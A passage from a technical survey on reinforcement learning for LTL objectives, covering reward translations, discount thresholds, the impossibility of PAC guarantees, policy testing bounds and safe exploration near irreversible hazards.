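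They also show that the scheme with two discount factors is equivalent to one with a single factor and an extra sink state. The larger factor applies everywhere, and each step from an accepting state has a small probability of moving to the sink and ending the run, which has the same effect as stronger discounting. For r = 0.1, the factors are 0.9 and 0.99, so this probability is 1 − 0.9/0.99, or about 0.09. The rewards increase slightly to compensate.

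Shao and Kwiatkowska give explicit values for a designer who knows the number of states |S| and the smallest non-zero transition probability p. The upper limit on the reward for acceptance is U = p/|S|, and the discount factor is

γ = 1 − 1/(|S|²/p + |S|/p).

They state that these values are sufficient for optimality. For the original two routes, with three states and p = 0.05, the formula gives γ = 0.9958, which is above the required 0.9942.

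However, the formula does not work in general. Suppose that the fast route fails once in 1,000 runs and the slow route's chance of arriving is 0.001 per step. The formula then gives γ = 0.99992, at which the fast route has a value of 0.999 and the slow route only 0.923. The slow route has the higher value only if γ is above 0.999999. Counting all nine pairs of environment and automaton states instead of three states raises the formula's γ only to 0.99999. The formula depends on how long the robot may wait, but not on how close the second-best policy is to the best one. The learned policy is therefore not optimal, although the mistake is small here because the fast route has a satisfaction probability of 0.999.

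A designer can choose γ even closer to 1, and in Shao and Kwiatkowska's test, raising it from 0.99 to 0.995 did no harm. But setting γ very close to 1 makes learning harder. Kazemi, Perez and colleagues (2025), in *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives*, point out that most algorithms for discounted rewards become less stable as γ approaches 1. The values of good and bad actions also move closer together. With γ = 0.99999, a wasted step on the way to the goal changes the value by only about 0.00001, and a neural network's estimates may not be accurate enough to reflect this difference.

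### Nearly the highest reward can still be unsafe

In practice, a learner finds a policy whose return is only close to the highest. With γ = 0.995, the slow route has a return of 0.909 and the fast route 0.896. The slow route correctly ranks higher, but a learner whose estimates are off by 0.02 may choose the fast route, whose probability of satisfying the specification is 0.1 lower.

For safety specifications, this problem has a deeper cause, which Alur and colleagues illustrate with an example adapted from Littman and colleagues. In essence, a robot stands on a ledge above a pit. If it tries to stay, it remains on the ledge with probability p and otherwise falls into the pit. If it jumps, it falls with probability p and otherwise lands somewhere permanently safe.

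With p = 1, staying is safe and jumping always violates the specification. With p = 0.999999, a robot that always stays will eventually fall, while a jump succeeds once in a million attempts, so the best policy is to jump immediately. Changing the transition probabilities by one in a million therefore switches the best policy from always staying to one that has no chance of satisfying the specification when p = 1.

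With discounted rewards, this small change in p does not change which action is better. If falling gives a reward of −1 and γ = 0.95, the expected discounted return from staying is 0 when p = 1 and about −0.00002 when p = 0.999999. The return from jumping is about −0.95 in both cases, so staying remains the better choice.

Alur and colleagues use this difference to prove that no step-by-step translation from safety specifications to discounted rewards can guarantee both of the following for all transition probabilities:

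- A policy with the highest return has the highest satisfaction probability.
- A policy whose return is close enough to the highest has nearly the highest satisfaction probability.

The translation doesn't depend on p, so it produces the same rewards for both versions of the ledge. When p is very slightly below 1, the first guarantee implies that a policy with the highest return must jump. Discounted returns barely change when p rises to 1, so this policy still has nearly the highest return there. The second guarantee then implies that it is nearly safe, which is a contradiction because it always falls when p = 1.

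The proof covers translations that take at most a fixed number of real steps for each step of the learning problem. Alur and colleagues leave open whether translations without this limit could do better. They note that such translations might be hard to simulate, because a single step could take arbitrarily long.

### A translation that needs no threshold

In *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives*, Le, Wagner and colleagues (2024) answer the question about average rewards that Alur and colleagues left open. They show how to translate any LTL formula into a reward machine. Whatever the transition probabilities are, a policy that maximizes the long-run average reward from this machine also maximizes the probability of satisfying the formula. A reinforcement learning algorithm still has to explore to find such a policy.

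They first show that the reward needs memory. Suppose a car must visit a petrol station exactly once. A run that visits it once and then waits at home forever has the same long-run average reward as a run that always waits at home, because a single trip doesn't affect an infinite average. A reward that depends only on the current transition therefore cannot distinguish the two runs, even if the designer knows all the probabilities. The designer can distinguish them by using a machine that counts visits to assign the reward.

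The general construction begins with the product of the MDP and a Rabin automaton. An end component is a set of product states with some allowed actions in each. By using only those actions, a run can stay in the set forever and get from any state in it to any other. An end component is accepting if a run that keeps visiting all its states satisfies the formula. With probability 1, a run that satisfies the formula eventually enters an accepting end component and never leaves it.

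If the reward were 1 at each step inside such a component, a robot could earn the full reward without satisfying the specification. For G F charger, the charger and the cell next to it can form an accepting end component, and a robot could wait in the neighbouring cell forever without ever charging. Le and colleagues therefore choose one action for each state so that a robot that follows these actions keeps visiting every state of a smaller accepting component. For the charger, the actions would be "enter" in the neighbouring cell and "leave" at the charger. The machine gives a reward of 1 at each step while the robot follows these actions, and 0 forever once it deviates.

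The robot's average reward then doesn't depend on how often it visits the charger, because every step of the prescribed loop earns 1. The proof by Alur and colleagues for "infinitely often" doesn't apply here, because this machine uses the states and actions as well as the labels.

Building this machine requires knowing which transitions are possible, but not how likely they are. The full construction removes this requirement by having the machine record every transition in the run so far and compute the end components from that record. After a wrong action, the reward drops to 0, but it can return if the robot discovers a new transition. A run might earn rewards for a while in a component that only appears to be accepting. But if the robot keeps taking the same actions, it will with probability 1 eventually see all their possible results, including any that lead out of the component.

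This record makes the machine very large. The two-route example has three environment states, three automaton states and two actions, so the definition allows 3 × 3 × 2 × 3 = 54 transitions and therefore 2⁵⁴, or about 18 quadrillion, possible records. Most of these records can never occur in this environment, but the number still grows exponentially with the size of the product. If the designer knows which transitions are possible, the machine needs only about as many states as the automaton.

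Le and colleagues prove that a policy's average reward is never higher than its satisfaction probability, and that the highest values of the two are equal. A policy whose average reward is within 0.01 of the highest therefore has a satisfaction probability within 0.01 of the highest. This is consistent with the result about discounted rewards, because average rewards are as sensitive to tiny changes as safety specifications are. On the ledge, the average reward for staying is 1 if p = 1 and 0 if p = 0.999999. Translating the specification into average rewards avoids the error that discounting introduced, but a learner may still be unable to tell how close its policy is to the best one.

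### Learning from average rewards

Le and colleagues also give a learning algorithm that eventually finds the best policy. In each round, it runs an existing PAC algorithm for discounted rewards. Round k uses a discount factor of 1 − 1/k, a permitted error of 1/k, and a failure probability of at most 1/k². The sum of these failure probabilities is finite (at most about 1.64), so with probability 1 only finitely many rounds fail, and from some round onwards every policy the algorithm returns is optimal. This answers another question that Alur and colleagues had left open, which was whether any learning algorithm converges to the best policy for all LTL formulas.

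For the robot with two routes, the discount factor first passes the threshold in round 172. If the slow route's chance is 0.005 per step, this happens only in round 1,792. The algorithm doesn't require the threshold as an input, but it cannot indicate when the discount factor has passed it. The guarantee therefore puts no limit on the number of samples needed, and no algorithm could provide such a limit for all LTL formulas. The proof also assumes finitely many states and actions and a learner that can observe the full state.

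Most algorithms for average rewards need a stronger assumption, that the MDP is communicating. This means that for any two states, some policy can get from the first to the second. The two-route robot violates the assumption because it cannot leave the goal or the pit. The machine for the petrol station violates it too, because a car that has made two visits can never go back to having made only one.

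Kazemi and colleagues accept this assumption for the environment and restrict the formulas instead. They consider absolute liveness specifications. No finite run can violate such a specification, and a run that satisfies it still does so after any finite sequence of steps is added to the beginning. G F charger and F G charger qualify, but G ¬pit does not. For any satisfiable formula φ, F φ is an absolute liveness specification. Replacing G ¬pit with F G ¬pit, however, allows the robot to fall into the pit any finite number of times. The method therefore suits tasks in which the robot can make up for every mistake, but not strict safety requirements.

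In return, the robot can learn in one continuous run without anyone returning it to the start. An ordinary product would prevent this, because the automaton for F G charger has a "failed" state that it never leaves. Kazemi and colleagues build reward machines that avoid such traps. Their learner uses differential Q-learning, which keeps an estimate r̄ of the average reward. After a reward R and a move to state s′, it adjusts Q(s, a) towards

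R − r̄ + the highest estimate in s′.

The method does not require choosing a discount factor. In experiments, it reliably found optimal policies in continuous runs, including cases where earlier methods failed because the product was not communicating. When the robot could return to the start, the method's training time was competitive with that of the earlier methods.

The translation by Le and colleagues generally produces multichain MDPs, in which a run can end up in one of several regions that it cannot leave, each with its own average reward. *Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning for Multichain MDPs* (2026) uses a hierarchical decomposition to learn in such MDPs, and *Policy Gradient Algorithms in Average-Reward Multichain MDPs* (2026) discusses whether the average reward changes continuously with the policy. On the ledge with p = 1, it does not change continuously. A policy that always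 stays averages 1, while one that jumps with any fixed positive probability at each step, however small, averages 0. An algorithm that improves its policy gradually while keeping some randomness in its choices would therefore get no sign that staying forever is best.

### Changing the objective

Another response is to discount the formula as well as the reward. In *Policy Synthesis and Reinforcement Learning for Discounted LTL*, Alur, Bastani and colleagues (2023) use a logic with the same operators as LTL, in which each run has a value between 0 and 1. For a discount factor λ below 1:

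- "Eventually a" has the value λⁿ if a is first true at step n, and 0 if it is never true.
- "Always a" has the value 1 − λⁿ if a is first false at step n, and 1 if it is never false.
- "And" takes the smaller of two values, "or" takes the larger, and "not" subtracts the value from 1.

If all operators have the same discount factor, a reward machine can reproduce these values exactly as discounted rewards, so the reward and the objective agree. PAC learning is also possible, because events in the distant future hardly affect the value:

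| Objective | Memory that the best policy needs | Computing the best policy from a known model | PAC learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward machine with discounting | finite | possible | possible |
| LTL | finite | possible | impossible |
| Discounted LTL, one discount factor | finite | possible | possible |
| Discounted LTL, several discount factors | can be infinite | open question | possible |

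But the new objective has a different meaning. With λ = 0.95, the discounted version of F goal ∧ G ¬pit gives the fast route a value of 0.855 and the slow one 0.487, as in the first calculation. The robot still takes the fast route and ends in the pit one time in ten, but under the new objective this is the correct solution. For the robot at the edge of the pit, the discounted version of "never fall in" gives staying a value of 0.981 and crossing 0.905, so the best policy is again to stay, even though the robot is then certain to fall eventually. The discounted objective is reasonable if delaying a failure is worth almost as much as preventing it, as it might be for a machine that will soon go out of service, but it is a poor substitute for a requirement that must hold permanently.

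Discounted LTL can also trade one requirement against another. Suppose a robot must reach a goal without ever entering a wet area, but the only way to the goal leads through it. No run satisfies the LTL formula. With λ = 0.99, the best policy for the discounted version waits for about 69 steps and then crosses the wet area, for a value of about 0.5. Never crossing has a value of 0 because the robot never reaches the goal. The designer may not have wanted this compromise, and the length of the wait depends entirely on λ.

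Littman and colleagues proposed a related logic, geometric LTL, in 2017. Its temporal operators have deadlines that arrive with the same probability at each step. If this probability is 0.05, requiring the robot to reach the goal before the deadline has the same effect as a discount factor of 0.95, so the robot again takes the fast route. Alur, Bastani and colleagues object that the meaning of nested operators in this logic is unclear.

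A fixed deadline also makes PAC learning possible, and the designer can base it on the task rather than on the unknown transition probabilities. If the two-route robot must reach the goal within 20 steps and never enter the pit, its best policy is to try the slow route for 19 steps and then take the fast one if it has not reached the goal. This policy succeeds with a probability of about 0.96. However, it must keep track of time, and some distinctions between specifications disappear. As Alur, Bastani and colleagues point out, "infinitely often" and "eventually always" both mean that the proposition is true at the last step in a logic for finite runs.

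## What finite exploration cannot establish about safety

The learning algorithm of Le and colleagues eventually finds the best policy for any LTL formula, but nobody can say in advance how many steps it will need, and a better reward would not change this. A rare accident may never occur in a finite number of trials but become likely over a long period of use.

### What a PAC guarantee promises

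The user of a PAC algorithm picks two small numbers, ε and δ. The algorithm collects N samples, each consisting of an action and the state that followed it, and returns a policy. With probability at least 1 − δ, this policy's probability of satisfying the specification must be within ε of the highest possible. For ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, at least 99 out of 100 training attempts should, on average, give a policy within 0.05 of the best. The δ allows for unlucky training data, and the ε allows for a policy slightly worse than the best.

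Yang and colleagues let N depend on ε, δ, the formula and the numbers of states and actions, but not on the transition probabilities, because the learner does not know them. They also require N to grow at most polynomially in 1/ε, 1/δ and the numbers of states and actions.

### Two buildings that look the same

Yang and colleagues need only two environments with three states each for their argument. In both, a robot stands in a hall with two doors that usually stick, and it can only push the left door or the right one. With probability p the door opens, and the robot goes through and cannot return. Otherwise it stays in the hall. In building 1 the left door leads home and the right door leads to a pit. In building 2 the doors are swapped.

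The specification is G ¬pit. In either building, a robot that always pushes the door to its home satisfies the specification with probability 1, and one that always pushes the other door ends in the pit with probability 1. The robot does not know which building it is in and can find out only by getting a door to open. The chance that at least one of N pushes opens a door is 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ.

| Chance p per push | Chance of seeing a door open in 1,000 pushes | Pushes needed for a 95% chance | Chance of entering the pit within 10,000 pushes of the wrong door |
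|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | over 99.9% | 300 | almost 100% |
| 0.001 | 63% | 3,000 | over 99.9% |
| 0.0001 | 9.5% | 30,000 | 63% |
| 0.00001 | 1% | 300,000 | 9.5% |

For p = 0.0001, a learner that stops after 1,000 pushes has probably never seen a door open. If it then settles on the wrong door, the robot will probably be in the pit within 10,000 steps, or less than three hours at one step per second.

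Yang and colleagues turn this into a lower bound on the number of samples:

1. As long as no door has opened, the learner's data are equally likely in both buildings.
2. The satisfaction probabilities of any policy in the two buildings add up to 1, because the push that finally opens a door leads home in one building and to the pit in the other. A policy that is safe with probability 0.97 in building 1 is safe with probability 0.03 in building 2.
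3. For ε below 0.5, a policy can therefore be nearly optimal in only one of the buildings. A learner that has seen no door open fails in at least one of them with probability ½ or more, even if it chooses its policy at random.
4. The probability that no door opens in N pushes is (1 − p)ᴺ, so in that building the learner fails with probability at least ½(1 − p)ᴺ. This is at most δ only if N ≥ log(2δ) / log(1 − p).

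For p = 0.0001 and δ = 0.05, the bound is about 23,000 samples. It is lower than the 30,000 in the table because a learner that has seen nothing can still guess correctly half the time.

As p approaches zero, the bound grows without limit, so no N is large enough for every building. An algorithm that always stops after a million samples has only a 1% chance of seeing a door open in a building where p = 0.00000001. More computing power would not help, because the data do not contain the answer. Yang and colleagues prove the result even for learners that can place the robot in any state before each sample, as some simulators allow.

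### Which formulas allow a guarantee

The same two buildings rule out a guarantee for F home, because a run that leaves the hall reaches home exactly when it avoids the pit. Yang and colleagues extend the argument to every LTL formula that no fixed horizon can decide. For each such formula, there is a run that repeats some loop forever, and its result can still change after any number of laps. For example, a run that keeps returning to the charger satisfies G F charger, but after a million laps the robot could still leave for good and violate it. The proof replaces the hall with such a loop and makes the two doors lead to futures with opposite results.

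A formula such as a ∧ X a has no such run, because nothing after the second step can change the result. For these formulas, Yang and colleagues obtain a PAC guarantee by translating the formula into an automaton for finite runs, giving a reward of 1 when the automaton accepts, and applying an existing PAC algorithm for tasks of fixed length. The expected total reward equals the probability of satisfying the formula. Together, the two halves of the proof show that an LTL formula allows a PAC guarantee in all environments if and only if its truth is always settled within some fixed number of steps.

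Alur and colleagues proved independently that no PAC algorithm exists for the class of safety specifications. Their learner runs forever and outputs a new policy after each step, and a PAC guarantee would limit the total number of bad policies it ever outputs. In their proof, a robot can stay on a ledge or move to a platform. In environment 1, the ledge is safe forever, but the platform fails at each step with a tiny probability. In environment 2, the platform is safe forever and the ledge may fail, so no policy is nearly optimal in both environments.

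Suppose an algorithm is guaranteed, with probability 0.9, to output at most 1,000 bad policies. If the probability of failure is 0.00005 per step, the chance of no failure in the first 2,001 steps is at least 0.9 in either environment. So with probability at least 0.8, no failure occurs and at least 1,001 of the learner's 2,001 policies are good for the environment it is in. But without a failure, the learner's observations are the same in both environments. The probability that no failure occurs and most policies are good for environment 1 would therefore have to be at least 0.8, and so would the same probability for environment 2. The same 2,001 policies cannot be mostly good for both, so these two events exclude each other. Their probabilities cannot add up to 1.6, so the guarantee cannot hold.

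Yang and colleagues point out that this theorem shows only that some safety specification has no guarantee. Their own result is broader because it applies to each individual formula without a fixed horizon. Alur and colleagues add that average rewards can express safety specifications, so average rewards cannot have a PAC guarantee either.

### An experiment with fifteen algorithms

Yang and colleagues also measured how existing algorithms behave as p shrinks. They combined five ways of deriving a reward from an LTL formula, including the rewarded sink and the two discount factors, with three learning algorithms (Q-learning, double Q-learning and SARSA). They tested these 15 methods on F h in the two-door environment, where h is the good state, using five values of p from 0.1 to 0.001 and 21 sample counts from 10 to 100,000. For each of the 105 combinations of p and sample count, they repeated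 training until they could estimate, with a standard deviation of at most 0.01, how often the learned policy came within 0.1 of the best satisfaction probability.

For each p, this success rate rose from 0 to 1 as the number of samples grew, but the rise took more samples when p was smaller. All 15 methods showed this pattern. Someone who does not know p therefore cannot tell whether 10,000 samples are enough.

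Yang and colleagues' lower bound on the number of samples needed for a 90% success rate grows roughly in proportion to 1/p, from about 15 samples for p = 0.1 to about 1,600 for p = 0.001. They describe the number needed as growing exponentially as p decreases, but their values of p shrink by a constant factor from one test to the next, so growth in proportion to 1/p would also multiply the number by a constant factor each time.

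In a second test, a robot had to reach a goal in a grid with traps, and at each step it stayed where it was with a probability between 0.6 and 0.9. The results followed a similar pattern with up to 150,000 samples. This test is better evidence about ordinary tasks than the first, which used the environment from the proof. Neither test used a pure safety formula.

### What the theorem leaves possible

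The theorem concerns the worst-case environment, so it does not imply that learning is hard in a particular building or that a policy learned there is bad. If one push in ten opens a door, 29 pushes give a 95% chance of seeing it open. But the learner has no way to know that it is in a building where doors open this often. Alur and colleagues note that existing algorithms often work well in practice, even with continuous states, and suggest that realistic environments may have additional structure that makes learning possible.

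The theorem also does not rule out convergence in the limit. With probability 1, a robot that keeps pushing doors, and restarts in the hall each time it goes through one, will eventually see a door open. From then on it knows which door is right. This learner converges to the best policy for every p above zero, but until a door opens it has no information about how much longer it must wait.

*Reinforcement Learning for Reachability* (2026) follows this direction and gives a learning method that converges to the best policy for reaching a goal in an unknown MDP. It cites the work of Le and colleagues as the only earlier convergence result for LTL but, unlike that work, does not convert the formula into rewards. Standard automaton constructions reduce satisfying an LTL formula to reaching certain states, so the method also leads to one for LTL. The guarantee holds in the limit, so it still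 does not bound the number of samples needed.

### Assumptions that restore a guarantee

Each known way around the theorem either adds information about the environment or changes the objective.

If the robot must avoid the pit only for the next H steps, very small probabilities stop mattering, because an accident with probability p per step happens within H steps with probability at most Hp. The PAC algorithm that Yang and colleagues use has a sample bound with two main terms, which grow with H³ and H⁴. Doubling the horizon therefore multiplies them by 8 and 16, before counting the larger automaton. The formula can also become long, since "a holds for 100 steps" needs 100 terms in LTL. The main drawback is that the finite property is weaker than the infinite one, so a robot that satisfies "no pit for 10,000 steps" may fall in at step 10,001. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision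 Policies with Guarantees* (2026) notes that many methods learn such finite variants of LTL because the infinite properties are hard to learn.

Brázdil and colleagues (2014) give a PAC algorithm for users who can state a lower bound on all non-zero transition probabilities. If every possible transition has a probability of at least 0.001, any particular result of an action has at least a 95% chance of appearing in 3,000 tries. The bound has to come from outside the data. If the user sets it at 0.001 but the true probability of an accident is 0.0001, the learner has a 74% chance of seeing no accident in 3,000 tries and treating the action as safe.

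**Known possible transitions.** Fu and Topcu (2014) assume that the user knows which transitions are possible, though not how likely they are. In the two buildings, a robot with this knowledge needs no exploratory pushes, because it knows which door can lead to the pit and uses the other one. In larger environments the learner still has to estimate probabilities, for example when every route carries some risk. According to Yang and colleagues, the number of samples also depends on how long the MDP takes to reach a steady state, which the user would have to know as well. Someone must therefore list every way an accident can happen, and the guarantee does not cover accidents missing from the list.

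The algorithm in *A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-Regular Objectives in MDPs* (Perez, Somenzi and Trivedi, 2023) requires one number, the ε-recurrence time T, which describes how quickly short runs reveal long-term behaviour. In a finite MDP, every run under a fixed policy that uses only the current state eventually enters a region that it never leaves. For such a policy, T is the number of steps within which, with probability at least 1 − ε, a run has visited every state of such a region twice. For an MDP, T is the longest such time over all these policies.

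If a robot on a ledge falls with probability 0.0001 per step, it eventually ends up in the pit, and for ε = 0.05 the recurrence time is about 30,000 steps. A user who sets T = 100 is therefore assuming that no policy leads to an accident that takes this long.

The algorithm of Perez and colleagues uses no reward. It estimates a model from samples and computes policies from that model, but it still has to explore to get the samples:

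1. The learner counts how often it has tried each action in each state. Until it has k tries, its model treats the action as certain to satisfy the formula.
2. It computes the best policy for this optimistic model.
3. It follows the policy for T steps from the starting state and updates the counts. Because untested actions look perfect, the policy seeks them out, including any that lead to a trap.
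4. It stops when T steps of its policy can lead only to states whose actions it has all tried k times.

The learner's current policy is worse than a set tolerance for at most on the order of |S|³|A|T³/ε⁴ steps, ignoring logarithms, where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions. Perez and colleagues tested the method on a small grid in which a robot had to keep visiting two cells and avoid a trap. The product MDP had 12 states and 4 actions, and T was 19. With ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.1, their formula for k gives about 71 million tries for each of the 48 state-action pairs, or up to 3.4 billion in total. The program took about 40 minutes, but a physical robot taking one step per second would need more than 100 years to make 3.4 billion tries.

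With the required k, the theorem guarantees a satisfaction probability within 6ε = 0.3 of the best, with probability at least 0.9. Every policy that Perez and colleagues observed was optimal, and they conclude that k may be larger than necessary. In a second test, much smaller values were usually enough, but the guarantee does not cover them.

A known minimum transition probability also gives an upper bound on T, but a very loose one. In this grid, the robot stays in place with probability 0.2. If that is the smallest transition probability, the bound for ε = 0.05 is about 22 billion steps, while the true value is 19.

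*Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2023) describes a large class of objectives that can be learned without knowledge of the environment. These objectives are uniformly continuous, which means that for every ε > 0 there is a horizon H such that any two runs with the same first H steps have values within ε of each other. Discounted rewards meet this condition. For example, if a robot receives a single reward of 1 at its goal and γ = 0.95, everything after step 90 changes the value by at most 0.01. G ¬pit does not meet it, because two runs can agree for a billion steps and still have the values 1 and 0.

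The proof cuts off each run at step H and treats the whole history up to that point as the state. With three states and two actions, there are about 10⁷⁰ possible histories of 90 steps. The 2023 paper therefore proves only that some finite number of samples is enough, and its definition of a PAC guarantee drops the polynomial limit that the 2021 paper imposed. Much more efficient algorithms exist for standard discounted rewards.

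The class includes discounted reward machines, geometric LTL and the scheme with two discount factors, as long as the designer fixes those factors. With factors of 0.99 and 0.99999, the horizon for an error of 0.01 is about 460,000 steps. The guarantee concerns the discounted return, not the probability of satisfying the formula, so it does not contradict the theorem about LTL. For the robot with two routes and γ = 0.95, a PAC algorithm with ε = 0.01 will almost certainly return a policy that takes the fast route, even though that route is less likely to satisfy the formula.

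The user can also let the algorithm report the error bound ε instead of choosing it in advance. In the approach of Ashok and colleagues (2019), the user sets a time budget, and the algorithm returns a policy with the smallest ε it can establish in that time. Yang and colleagues point out that this ε can be 1, which guarantees nothing about the policy.

### Bounds on regret

Some research measures a learner by its regret, which is the total reward the best policy would have collected in T steps minus the total the learner collected while learning. *Provably Efficient Exploration in Reward Machines with Low Regret* (2024) proves that for reward machines the worst-case regret grows at least in proportion to √(D·O·A·T). Here O is the number of environment states, A is the number of actions, and D, the diameter, is the average time the quickest policy takes to get from one state of the product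 MDP to another, for the pair of states where that time is longest. The bound holds even if the learner knows the machine and its rewards. Regret that grows only with √T is good for collecting reward, because 100 times as many steps bring only 10 times as much regret, so the average loss per step falls to a tenth.

The regret bound helps less with safety. It assumes that the product MDP is communicating, which rules out a pit that the robot cannot leave. If the robot could climb out, but the only way into some state were a transition with probability 0.0001, the diameter D would be at least 10,000. The bound depends on D, so it would depend on this unknown rare transition. The robot could also have a low average loss and still violate the specification many times, because regret measures lost reward, not whether a run satisfied the formula.

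### Testing a finished policy

Someone who cannot guarantee the result of learning can still test the learned policy. The tester freezes the policy, runs it for N independent episodes of fixed length and counts the violations. This is much easier than guaranteeing the result, because it concerns a single policy and a fixed horizon. Estimating the probability of a violation from this count requires no transition probabilities and does not depend on the number of states, so the method also works for neural networks and continuous environments.

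Suppose that no violation occurs. If the policy violates the specification in a fraction q of episodes, the chance of such a clean test is (1 − q)ᴺ. Setting this to 0.05 and solving for q gives 1 − 0.05^(1/N), which is close to 3/N for large N. With 95% confidence, the violation rate is therefore below about 3/N per episode:

| Episodes without a violation | Upper bound on the violation rate |
|---|---|
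| 100 | 3% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0003% |

A single violation in 1,000 episodes raises the upper bound on the violation rate from 0.3% to about 0.47%. The 95% confidence level refers to the test procedure. If the true rate is above 0.3%, 1,000 episodes will pass without a violation less than 5% of the time.

If the true violation rate equals the bound of 3/N, the chance of at least one violation in the next N episodes is 95%. A thousand clean episodes therefore do not rule out a policy that is very likely to fail during the next thousand. To show that the risk over the next 1,000 episodes is at most 1%, the tester needs about 300,000 clean episodes.

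The result also applies only to episodes of the length tested. A robot that falls from its ledge with probability 0.000001 per step has a 90% chance of completing 1,000 episodes of 100 steps without falling. The tester's conclusion that fewer than 0.3% of such episodes end in a fall is correct, but the robot is certain to fall eventually if it keeps operating on the ledge indefinitely.

Here too, the tester needs extra knowledge to draw conclusions about infinite runs. Perez and colleagues show that knowing the recurrence time of the fixed policy is enough. The tester runs episodes of length T and checks whether the states the robot keeps revisiting in each episode satisfy the formula. For ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, about 18,400 episodes give an estimate within 0.02 of the true satisfaction probability.

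Test episodes must also resemble later use. If the robot starts in the same room in every test, or the floor is always dry, the bound does not apply to other rooms or wet floors. Using the same tests to choose between policies causes another error. Suppose a team tests 20 policies, each with a violation rate of 3/N, and keeps one that shows no violations. Each policy has a 5% chance of showing none, so the chance that at least one does is 64%. Retraining a policy after every failed test until one succeeds causes the same error. The team can avoid it by choosing the final policy before testing it on new episodes.

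## How exploration violates a safety specification during training

Tests of a finished policy do not cover the runs in which the robot learned it. A reward determines which policy the learner is working towards, but it does not restrict the actions the learner takes during training. If the specification is G ¬pit, falling into the pit during a training run violates the specification in that run, no matter how good the policy later becomes.

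A penalty for entering the pit lowers the estimated value of an action only after the learner has fallen or seen other evidence of the danger. In the example with two routes, the fast route ends in the pit with probability 0.1, so the robot's first fall comes on the tenth attempt on average. One fall also gives little information about how dangerous the route is. To estimate the probability to within 0.05 with 95% confidence, the robot needs about 138 attempts, of which about 14 end in the pit.

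Some rewards derived from LTL contain no penalty. In the schemes with a rewarded sink or two discount factors, the reward is 0 both in the pit and while the robot waits at the start. If all of a Q-learner's estimates begin at 0, they stay at 0 however many times it falls before first reaching the goal. It can distinguish the pit from the start only after reaching the goal has raised the estimated value of the start.

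### The first visit

Suppose a robot must go through one of two doors that look the same, and there is a pit behind one of them. In environment A the pit is on the left, and in environment B it is on the right. The robot has observed the same things in both environments, so it opens the left door with the same probability q in both. It falls with probability q in A and 1 − q in B. These add up to 1, so at least one is ½ or more, whatever the reward or the learning algorithm.

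The doors in Yang and colleagues' proof usually stuck, so a learner could run out of samples before it saw one open. Here one attempt shows which door is safe, so if someone returns the robot to the start after a fall, it can choose the right door from the second run onwards. The task is therefore very easy to learn, but no learner can be sure of learning it without a fall. For any learner facing ten such pairs of doors in a row, some arrangement of the pits leaves at most a 1 in 1,024 chance of getting through the first run unharmed.

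*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) calls a similar example the "Heaven or Hell" problem. An untried action may lead to high or low reward forever, so the learner can neither ignore it nor safely try it. Most research avoids the problem by assuming that good performance later can make up for any error, for instance because someone resets the system or because the MDP is communicating. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020) likewise objects that much of the field studies only ergodic MDPs, in which, roughly, no mistake is permanent. Another approach compares the learner with a reference policy only in the states that the learner reaches. A robot in the pit scores perfectly by that measure, because no other action would now earn it more reward.

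To do better than chance at the doors, the robot needs information that it can get without trying them. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) lets the learner ask a mentor what to do. It measures success by multiplying the chances of avoiding catastrophe at each step, because an average can hide a large cumulative risk. A learner that avoids catastrophe with probability 0.999 at every step also has an average of 0.999, but its probability of getting through 1,000 steps is only about 0.37.

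In the worst case, any algorithm that asks a mentor for help less and less often is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor can always avoid one. Plaut and colleagues therefore assume that advice about one situation is almost right for similar situations, and that the mentor's policy belongs to a class that an algorithm could learn if mistakes were harmless. Under these assumptions, their algorithm's rate of questions falls to zero over time, and so does the gap between its overall chance of avoiding catastrophe and the mentor's.

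Without a mentor, the robot may still be able to abstain from acting. In the model in *Learning When Not to Learn* (Plaut, 2025), abstaining always gives a reward of 0, while acting gives at most 1 and can give an arbitrarily large negative reward. If every situation is far from anything familiar, the learner has no safe way to find out where acting would give a positive reward. If it abstains forever, its performance never gets closer to that of the best policy. A robot that abstains forever also violates a specification such as F goal ∧ G ¬pit, because it never reaches the goal.

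A designer can also give the learner initial beliefs about the environment. *Safeguarded Progress in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) compares learners that start with different beliefs about how often a move goes wrong. One started with the correct belief that a step away from an unsafe state has only a 1% chance of ending in that state. This learner probably moved next to unsafe states when a more pessimistic learner with the same experience would have refused. Each such move still carried a risk of slipping into an unsafe state, even though the belief was correct.

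### Random actions beside a hazard

A learner can enter a hazard while exploring even if all its value estimates are correct. Suppose such a learner is epsilon-greedy and picks one of its four actions at random 10% of the time. If one of the four leads into a pit when the learner is at the edge, it enters the pit with probability 0.1 × ¼ = 0.025 on each visit there. The probability that it enters at least once in 100 visits is 1 − 0.975¹⁰⁰, or about 92%. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) points out that exploration rules of this kind, and rules that treat untried actions as promising, make no attempt to avoid danger.

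Exploring less often reduces the risk but also slows learning. To keep the risk over 100 visits at 1%, the learner could act at random only 0.04% of the time. It would then try each action it currently rates as inferior about once in 10,000 visits, even though many of those actions may be harmless and useful.

Designers often let the exploration rate shrink during training instead. If the learner acts at random with probability 1/k on its k-th visit to the edge, the probability that it has entered the pit is 74% after 100 visits and 97% after a million. The convergence theorem for Q-learning requires the learner to try every action in every state infinitely often, so under any schedule that meets this condition, the learner eventually enters the pit. The designer could exclude the dangerous action from the random choice, as a shield does, but must know beforehand which action is dangerous.

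Methods for continuous actions have the same problem. In *LTL-Constrained Policy Optimization with Cycle Experience Replay*, Shah, Voloshin and colleagues (2024) train policies that draw each action from a bell curve centered on the preferred one. If a robot on a ledge falls whenever its action is more than two standard deviations too far to the left, it has a 2.3% chance of falling at each step and about a 90% chance of falling within 100 steps.

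### When exploration never finds the goal

Exploration can also fail because the robot never finds a run that satisfies the formula, so the derived reward stays at 0. Kwon, ElSayed-Aly and Feng (2024) warn in *Adaptive Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning* that learning from a reward given only for completing the task may take hundreds of thousands of episodes.

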